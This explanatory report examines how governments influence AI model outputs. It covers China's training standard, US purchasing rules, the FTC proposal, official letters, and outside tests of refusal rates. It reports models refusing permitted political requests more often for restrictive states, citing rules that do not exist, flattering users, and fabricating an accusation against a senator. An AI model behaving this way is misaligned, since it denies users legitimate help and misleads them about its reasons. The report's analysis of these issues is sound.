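# Disclosing Government Influence on AI Outputs: What Platform Transparency Reporting Can Teach

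## What counts as government influence on an AI model's answers?

Government influence on an AI model is any act by which a state changes, or tries to change, what the model says or refuses to say. The models here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then write answers to users' requests. A developer is a company or public body that trains such a model and decides how it should behave. Platforms are search engines, social networks and hosts, which carry content that other people made. Since 2010 platforms have published transparency reports, periodic accounts of the government requests they received and what they did about them. Whether AI developers should do the same depends first on what there would be to report.

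Suppose a court orders a social network to hide a post that insults a king. The network withholds the post, which means it blocks the post in that country but leaves it up elsewhere. The post's author may notice, and anyone who compares what users see inside and outside the country can tell that the post is missing. Now suppose an official asks a developer to make its model more cautious about the same king. The developer adjusts the training, and the next version refuses to write a satirical verse or writes a mild one. This change removes no existing text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. A softened answer is even harder to spot, because the user has no sharper version to compare it with.

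Liu and colleagues identify two further differences between restricting a model and moderating a platform. A restriction on a model applies to every request, however it is phrased, while a takedown applies to one item. The restriction also affects ordinary tasks such as drafting, translating and organising. Outsiders can measure a model's refusal rate, the share of test requests that it declines, but they cannot tell from it who wanted the refusals. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the reasons models give for their own refusals are unreliable. It found models citing rules that apparently did not exist.

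### The stages of building a model

Developers shape a model's answers at several stages, and a government can apply pressure at any of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists training data preparation, pretraining, post-training, and improvement after deployment. The request about the king would take a different form at each stage.

Developers and data workers begin by collecting, cleaning and filtering text. The filters reduce harmful content, remove duplicates and improve the balance of topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A government could ask a developer to drop foreign newspapers' coverage of the king, or to add the palace's own publications. It could equally ask for the removal of child abuse images or private medical records. Researchers have found that such curation of pretraining data greatly changes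 what a system can do and tends to do, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model through that text, often for months. The model predicts what comes next, and the training process adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Almost anything officials could ask for at this stage is really a request about data. They could ask for official sources to make up a larger share of the mix, or they could pay for extra pretraining on text in a national language. The effect is spread across the weights, so an inspector cannot look up the model's treatment of the king in any single number, although researchers are working on methods that trace a behaviour back to particular training examples.

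A pretrained model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it to behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, the main part of post-training, uses example answers and ratings in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better. Much of a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from this stage. Some developers also publish a model spec, a statement of how they intend their models to behave, and write their examples and rating guidelines to match. An official could ask a developer to add a guideline that classes mockery of the monarchy as harassment, or a batch of examples in which the model politely declines, and the developer could do either without changing the published spec.

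After training, the developer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The Oversight Board's tests used a very short one that told each model to be a helpful assistant and to follow the user's instructions exactly. Commercial products generally use much longer ones. A developer can add or delete a sentence about the king in minutes.

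Separate programs can also check the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers, which sort text, images and audio into categories in real time. The company combines them with blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation to detect child abuse material. A government could ask a developer to add the king's name to a blocklist that applies everywhere or only in that country.

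These stages overlap, and sometimes different companies handle different stages. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on another company's model inherits whatever that company agreed to. The Oversight Board warns that such clients may find it much harder to override a restriction in the underlying model than to add their own.

### The kinds of government act

States can also influence AI by means other than orders and requests. In October 2025, the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, launched its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. The brief classifies government acts by five types and three segments of the industry. Infrastructure covers chips, data centres, energy and raw inputs such as data. Development covers curating data and training and testing models. Deployment covers what happens after a product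 goes into commercial or public use.

| Type | What it covers | Example | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China requires training data to embody "core socialist values" | Development |
| Soft governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore offers AI Verify, a set of voluntary tests for responsible AI | Development |
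| Investment | Public money, and private money that the state steers | India's government funds datasets for training AI systems in local languages | Development |
| Procurement and use | Conditions that the state sets as a buyer or user of AI | The US administration moved in July 2025 to bar systems with "top-down ideological bias" from federal contracts | Deployment |
| Diffuse and informal intervention | General policies that happen to affect AI, and informal acts aimed at it | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias | Deployment |

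The taxonomy covers more than influence on answers, including energy policy and export controls on chips, which mostly affect who can build a model and how fast. India's datasets count as influence on answers because a model trained on them will answer differently in the languages they cover. A subsidy for a data centre normally does not count, unless the money comes with a condition about what the model may say.

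The types also overlap. The Global Network Initiative classifies the American contracting rule as procurement. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, focused on its effect, saying in a New York Times column reprinted by The Spokesman-Review that it "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning." Both descriptions can be right. A developer that wants government contracts may change its model for every customer without receiving a demand, and a log that records only demands would miss this influence.

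### Formal demands and informal pressure

A formal demand is a request with legal force, such as a court order or a regulator's written order. Informal pressure, or jawboning, is an attempt by officials to get a company to act through persuasion or threats, without a legal order. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the legal scholar Volokh (2025) distinguished persuasion, in which an official's position adds weight to an argument, from coercion, which involves an explicit or implicit threat of retaliation. It is generally unconstitutional for a US official to coerce a private company into suppressing protected speech, but courts have often allowed persuasion.

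Volokh calls the line between persuasion and coercion hazy, because a company may perceive an unstated threat in a request from an official who regulates it. In one of his examples, the Staten Island borough president wrote to a billboard company about a sign he found offensive. The letter contained no open threat, and the borough president had no direct control over billboards, but he did remark that the company drew "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find an implicit threat in those words.

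Much informal government action is lawful, and Lakier (2026) observes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that lawyers have long regarded it as an ordinary power of office. Álvarez Ugarte (2026) argues in *Ruling by bullying* that officials who warn of new regulation, often in private conversations, can achieve their goals without adopting any. Public warnings may have a similar effect. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". A cautious developer could retrain its models well before the Commission settled the text.

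A formal demand can still be jawboning, which is how Kazaryan and Haek class the Missouri attorney general's letters. Lakier told Platformer that the power to enforce consumer protection law does not entitle an attorney general to use the threat of enforcement to change how chatbots rank a president. The test is whether the law backs the particular change the official wants. Courts may take years to decide that, so a developer that reported only proven coercion would report very little, and very late. A usable record therefore has to include requests that look like mere persuasion.

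### Influence in training and after it

Training-time influence affects the data, examples or rules from which a model learns, and so becomes part of the model. Deployment-time influence affects a finished model's instructions, filters or availability. Liu and colleagues explain that the location matters because a restriction in the software that serves the model binds only that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights carries over to every copy and every product built on them. If the developer has released the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

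Influence at deployment resembles a platform's withholding of content more closely than influence through training does. The developer can confine a filter to one country and remove it when the law changes. It can also attach a user notice, a message telling the user that an answer was refused or changed, and why. If a model has learned in training to be mild about a king, the developer has no obvious point at which to send a notice. The effects of training can also cross borders. The Oversight Board queried models from Australia, through servers mostly in the United States, and still met refusals to criticise Thailand's king, though it could not establish whether any government had caused them. The Global Network Initiative urges governments to take particular care because retraining is difficult, so harm to people's rights may be hard to undo.

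The initiative itself separates development from deployment differently. Its brief lists rules on output filtering under development, although a developer can often comply with such a rule by adding a filter to a finished model.

### Deliberate influence and absorbed text

A state can change a model's answers without contacting the developer. Governments publish large amounts of free text and restrict what others publish, and developers collect training data online. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that models take on some of the slant of state-controlled media in this way. They believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintended. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning, in which someone plants text to corrupt a model, except that it requires no intent.

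*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* uses a narrower definition. It reserves the word "censorship" for restrictions that companies implement because a government compels them, as distinct from biases that models inherit from the societies whose text they learn from. That limit is sensible for a study of censorship but too narrow for a study of influence, because the user receives a state-shaped answer whether the cause is compulsion or inherited bias.

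Direct requests and text absorbed in training call for different kinds of disclosure. A developer can log a demand or a phone call, with the date and the official's name. For absorbed text, it can at most describe its training data and publish the results of its own tests. Waight and colleagues worry about a case between the two, in which a state produces text to influence future models. That influence would be deliberate, but the developer would still have no request to disclose.

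### Protective requests

Governments also press developers to protect people. A group of US Attorneys General wrote to thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calling for much stronger child-safety safeguards in their chatbots. One official may want a model to refuse to produce child abuse material, and another may want it to refuse to joke about a ruler. Both are asking the developer to change what the model refuses to do, and the developer would use the same methods, such as examples, prompts and filters, to satisfy either.

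The difference lies in the justification, and human rights law has a test for it. As the Global Network Initiative sets it out, a restriction on expression must rest on a public and precise law, serve a recognised aim such as the rights of others or public order, and be necessary, which includes being the least intrusive measure that would work. A ban on child abuse material easily passes this test. Under the Oversight Board's reading of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, laws that punish criticism of a head of state fail it.

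Many requests are less clear-cut. Volokh gives the example of national security officials who ask an editor to delay a story because it could get intelligence sources killed. An official might similarly ask a developer to stop its model from explaining a newly discovered software flaw until engineers have fixed it.

Nobody outside the company can apply the three-part test to a request they have never heard of. If developers had to report only improper requests, they would have to decide which ones were improper while depending on the governments making the requests for licences and contracts. A neutral definition avoids that. Developers would state in a transparency report who asked for what and how they responded, and listing a request to block abuse material would not imply wrongdoing.

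### What falls outside

Requests for user data can expose the people who typed the questions, but they don't change a model's answers. The Global Network Initiative notes that police in the United States and Britain have begun to demand chatbot logs. Requests to delay a model's release, or to limit it to selected customers, affect who can use the model and when, but they don't change its answers either.

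Either kind of request counts as government influence if it changes the model's answers. China requires developers to get a licence before deploying a model, and the Global Network Initiative describes the licence as another way to ensure compliance with censorship. A developer that retrains its model to get the licence has changed the model's answers to meet a government requirement. A privacy regulator's order to remove someone's personal data from the training set also counts if the model can then no longer answer questions about that person.

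## What have governments asked AI developers to change?

China's government has published the most specific demands, including limits on what training data may contain and refusal rates that models must meet. Other governments have relied mostly on purchasing conditions, proposals and letters. The officials who wrote the letters usually objected to a particular answer and left the developer to decide what to change in the model.

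### China's training rules

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, govern services offered to the public. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that more specific technical documents support the measures. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains a translation of an early set of technical requirements from 2024. Regulators then turned these requirements into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

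The standard restricts training data even before it is collected. A developer that wants to train on a news archive must first sample it, and may not collect it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer must sample the archive again under the same limit, then filter everything that remains using keywords, classifiers or human checks. The developer may use foreign data only in a reasonable combination with domestic data, but the standard does not set a ratio.

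When people label examples for training, at least one reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. For examples that teach ordinary skills, reviewers check a sample of each batch, and the developer must discard the whole batch if the reviewers find illegal content.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
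| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
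| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the standard's main text. The other figures are in an appendix of assessment methods labelled "for Reference", but an assessor who follows that appendix must fail a model that misses any of them. To pass, a model could answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer.

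A list of 31 risks defines what counts as unacceptable. Eight fall under socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism or pornography. The rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Because the 90% pass mark covers the whole list, nobody can tell from a model's score how much of its caution protects people rather than the state.

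That pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a developer cannot reach it with an output filter alone. The standard suggests working on the model itself. The developer can build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, fine-tune the model on approved examples and then test it again.

A model that refused every political question would also fail. The questions it should answer must include at least 20 on each of several subjects, including China's system, history, image, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must avoid the 31 risks. Developers must also take technical measures to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". These requirements go further than a takedown rule because they influence what answers include as well as what they leave out.

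It is uncertain how strictly officials apply the figures. The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor of compliance guidance, notes that recommended standards become obligatory in practice when regulators rely on them. The drafters wrote this one partly to support filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they release models.

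DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The public learned of the thresholds from the national standards committee, which put the text online on 30 June 2025. Providers must tell users about a service's limitations and give summary information on its models and algorithms, but the transparency clause does not require them to publish test results or keyword lists.

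### Conditions on US federal purchasing

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, directs US agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

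The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which the order attributes to the model's training. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order formally covers only federal purchases, and under its terms the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...". In his remarks, however, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

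On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires an agency seeking a language model to request the model's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The agency must also request a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

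An agency that wants more assurance may ask for further information, including:

- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect the accuracy of answers;
- system prompts, particularly instructions for cases where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
- the types of output that filters restrict;
- any training or development outside the United States, and the country where it happened;
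- any changes made to comply with a regulation from a government other than the US federal government;
- the results and methods of the vendor's own tests for bias.

The item on other governments' regulations comes close to requiring vendors to disclose government influence. A vendor that had adjusted its model to meet China's standard or a Colorado law would have to tell an agency that asked. But the item excludes the federal government's own influence, and it covers only regulations, so a vendor could leave out a request that a foreign minister made by phone. Vendors also give their answers only to the purchasing agency, and the guidance does not require the agency to publish them.

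Enforcement is also difficult. A Lawfare commentary points out that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual and give different responses to the same prompt. An agency that finds one slanted answer may not know whether it is a breach of contract or an accident.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected on the day Trump signed the order. He wrote to the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Senator Edward Markey's office, *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"*, 2025). Markey (2025) argued that the order's vague definition of neutrality and the high value of federal contracts would give companies a strong financial incentive to avoid answers that upset the administration. He urged them to fight the order.

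Markey also accused Republicans of a double standard for ignoring a post in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. The post is weak evidence of how xAI trained Grok, but his argument about incentives does not depend on it.

MarketBeat reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI stayed largely silent about the order. Outsiders therefore could not know whether any of them planned to change a model in response.

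The Pentagon has also used its position as a customer, but to demand fewer restrictions. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's systems "with zero restrictions", including for surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was about permitted uses, which a contract can settle without changing the model.

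A Commerce Department order in June 2026 affected only access to models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, the department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours.

### The FTC's proposal on ideological distortion

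The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 7 July, would apply the federal ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI systems, whether or not they supply the federal government.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, so customers expect this. A company that steers its model towards an ideological goal without telling customers may be deceiving them. The FTC gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to alter a factual answer to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Errors caused by the technology's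 limits do not count as distortion, although a company may still break the law if it misrepresents how often they occur.

A developer could protect itself by disclosing its model's aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect, which a line in the terms of service might not do. Arnold & Porter point out that the proposal leaves practical questions open, including how often a company must repeat the notice and whether a general statement that outputs comply with the law would be enough.

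The proposal also treats state laws as a possible cause of deception. The FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI Act appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool to reduce the risk of a discrimination claim in Colorado. Under the proposal, the developer could face a federal case if it had not told users about a change that departed from what they expect. Intending to obey state law would not be a defence. The FTC would thus push developers to disclose a state government's influence while exerting its own by judging which answers counted as distorted.

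Critics with different politics have asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The free-market Washington Legal Foundation warns in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026) that the agency could bring a case whenever it found a chatbot's answers insufficiently supported. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to respond that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgement.

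The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on the proposed statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. No final version had appeared by early December.

### Letters, advisories and inquiries

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had used a similar theory of consumer deception a year earlier. In July 2025 he sent Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta what Kazaryan and Haek call "formal demand letters", complaining that their chatbots had placed Trump last when a user asked them to rank the last five presidents "specifically regarding antisemitism". He called the answers misleading and suggested that the companies might be breaking state law by presenting their products as unbiased.

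In the letters, Bailey demanded "all documents" on suppressing or otherwise obscuring any input "to produce a deliberately curated response", as quoted by Platformer. That request could cover nearly every record of how a company trains a language model. Bailey did not specify a new ranking or a stage of the model to change, but he made clear which answer he disliked. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. An attorney general can use internal messages to embarrass a company and then demand policy changes.

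The public learned of the letters from Bailey's press release. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer, and none of the developers publicly argued that its chatbot should be free to give the answer. Bailey had earlier been a plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social networks to remove posts.

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, seeking to protect users from "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not, and a delusional output may reinforce a user's false beliefs. The attorneys general connected such outputs with deaths and harm to children. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and warnings to users who had seen harmful outputs, and gave the companies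 until 16 January 2026 to commit.

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A serious response would therefore involve changes to post-training, as a response to Bailey might. The attorneys general published their letter, but it is harder to learn which training changes, if any, each company made because of it.

In February 2024, a user posted an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot to a question about whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The answer mentioned that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, replied publicly that the answer violated Indian law. On 1 March, his ministry issued an industry-wide advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models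 to the public, and to ensure that their models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

The permission requirement applied to a model's availability, while the demand on bias could affect any stage. The ministry dropped the permission requirement on 15 March after start-ups criticised it. Google had responded to the original complaint by saying that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. On 12 March it announced limits on election questions in India, but it had been planning election restrictions in several countries since the previous year, so the timing alone does not show that the advisory caused the limits in India. The public knew about the dispute because the minister had conducted it on social media.

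Google withdrew a model from one of its own services after one US senator complained. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive on 30 October 2025 about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had fabricated an accusation, with links that did not support it. Blackburn called this defamation, demanded an explanation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

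Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could query it directly. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers. The removal did not change Gemma's weights, so copies people had already downloaded could still produce the false story. Blackburn had a personal interest in Gemma's answer, but her complaint was legitimate because the accusation was false. She published her letter, and Google announced the removal but did not present it as a response to her.

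In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Platformer counts 16 companies. *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by The Star, names five and mentions ten others. Both reports describe the demands as subpoenas, but the committee sent letters requesting documents by 27 March.

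The documents show what Jordan's committee wanted to investigate, including efforts to "advance equity" in AI and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". Those phrases describe broad aims that the Biden administration had promoted openly. A request for documents does not show that any official told a developer to change a particular answer or threatened a company that refused. If officials made such requests privately, the companies have the records.

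### A chatbot run by the government

A government that runs its own chatbot can change the answers without sending a written request to anyone outside government. Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for information about federal services, on 29 September 2026. That day, when asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it said that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the result. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

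Agence France-Presse compared the chatbot's answers in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), published by The Straits Times, but could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the service to give accurate information. An overnight change fits a new instruction or filter better than retraining, but this is a guess without a record of updates. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on other subjects. On 30 September, for example, it rejected his claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever.

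Outsiders noticed the reversal because the first answer had already attracted attention. On the first day, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had posted a screenshot of another answer, in which the chatbot said that Biden had won. The answer to a less famous question could have changed without anyone having saved the earlier version. A log of outside requests would probably not include this case, because the people who wanted the change and the people who could make it may have worked for the same government.

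### How the cases became known

Leaving aside the Pentagon dispute and the Commerce Department's order, which concerned permitted uses and access, none of these nine cases first became public through a developer's own reporting. Officials or public bodies disclosed eight of them: China's rules, the federal purchasing conditions, the FTC's proposal, the Missouri letters, the attorneys general's letter, India's complaint and advisory, Blackburn's letter and the House inquiry. Users and journalists noticed the change on America.gov. Google commented publicly on Gemini and Gemma only after officials had made their complaints public.

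The count covers only influence that somebody wanted to publicise or happened to notice. Bailey and Blackburn gained attention by releasing their letters. An official who asks for a change in a private meeting has no such reason to reveal the request, and it will not appear in a list like this one unless the developer discloses it.

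## Can outside tests show that a government shaped a model?

Even when a developer keeps a government's request private, outsiders can test the finished model to see whether it treats some governments more gently than others. Tests can sometimes also show at which stage of development the difference arose. Showing that an official asked for it is much harder. In 2026 the Oversight Board counted how often models refuse to criticise governments, while Waight and colleagues traced state media from training data into models' answers.

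### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven requests about a leader or institution. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. Of the last two, one asked the model to justify violence against the leader or institution, and the other asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence.

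The Board made these requests about ten jurisdictions. It classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because they actively enforce laws that punish criticism of the authorities. It classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive because they have no such laws or show little sign of enforcing them. In each jurisdiction it chose four targets: an office, a named office-holder, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The Board made each request five times because a model's answers can vary. It collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses, with 476 lost to technical failures.

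The study sent every request in English from Australia in March 2026. It accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the services' extra content filters, so a refusal most likely came from the model itself. Software then sorted the responses, and if a flyer praised its target, the software counted it as a refusal. The software's labels matched people's independent labels on 97% of 390 responses.

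When asked for flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 27. A range this wide is unsurprising because the comparison covers only ten places.

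The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusal rate, permissive | Refusal rate, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls "Claude Sonnet 4", has the widest gap in the table. It refused all five requests for a flyer against each of China's president, Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and Thailand's king, but wrote every flyer against President Trump and King Charles.

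The gap appeared in only some kinds of requests. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions and refused nearly all requests involving violence (94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones). A blanket rule against discussing restrictive governments would probably have raised refusals to give opinions too.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones. The DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for much of the difference on protest. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave on China's authorities favoured them.

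A country's speech laws don't perfectly predict refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against him. The models might have been avoiding disputes that involve China, which would help explain Taiwan's result, but the Board did not test that explanation.

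### Why a model's stated reason is not evidence

When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not generate content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult royalty. A user in Australia might take this as an admission that Google enforces Thai law abroad.

But a model produces its explanation like the rest of its answer, by predicting plausible text. It has no record of the decisions its developer made in training. News reports and legal commentary often mention the Thai king alongside lèse-majesté prosecutions, so a model that refuses for some other reason may still cite the law. The same explanation could result from a Thai official's request or a general instruction to respect local law. All six developers tell their users not to break local laws, according to the Oversight Board.

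Some of the explanations models give for refusing are demonstrably wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Its stated reason was a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not refuse the same request about President Trump. The contradiction shows that the stated rule was not the real one, but not what the real rule was.

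### What the Board's study leaves open

The Board says it cannot determine what caused the differences. It suggests that models may have picked up weak associations from training data, and that the more consistent refusals probably come from later tuning. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, goes a little further in *An Export We Don't Want*. He writes that the "clear implication" is that models "are somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries". That wording fits any cause from a government order to an accident of training.

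Restrictive countries differ from permissive ones in more than their laws. Organising a protest is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, so a developer could produce the same gap by training its model to avoid putting people at risk, without having any government in mind. This explanation would also fit the Board's finding that models generally refused to write flyers more often than limericks, since a flyer can bring people out to protest.

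Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This difference makes it less likely that Google was simply following a government order. If Google had agreed to a government's demand as a matter of company policy, it would have had to apply the policy to only one of the two models. Flash's lack of refusals also shows that a developer can train a capable model on web text without producing these refusals.

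Each model received only eight distinct requests for critical material per jurisdiction, two for each of four targets. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows why samples of that size call for caution. When he screened 46 models with eight prompts per condition, many seemed to treat topics sensitive to China's Communist Party differently from matching Western topics. With 32 prompts, the effect remained only in a few Chinese models and vanished in all the leading Western models. His result does not contradict the Board's, because he asked about events, such as the Tiananmen Square killings paired with the Kent State shootings, and did not request protest flyers. But it means the Board's averages deserve more trust than its results for a single model and country.

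The Board's report also appears to contain an error. Its text says that Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but its table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for that model. Swapping the table's rows for Google's and DeepSeek's models would make the figures match the text.

Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models. The Board says it commissioned a review from an outside firm, Duco Advisors, and that Meta had no role in the research. Calvert welcomed the findings but called their cause an "unresolved, black-box issue". Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*.

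### State media in the training data

In a paper published in Nature in May 2026, Waight and colleagues tested whether a government's control of its own media could change models built by foreign companies. They ran six studies, each testing one part of that process.

Companies don't reveal exactly what they train on, so the researchers first looked for state-written text in CulturaX, a public dataset built from web crawls. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted two documents as a match if the pair shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third.

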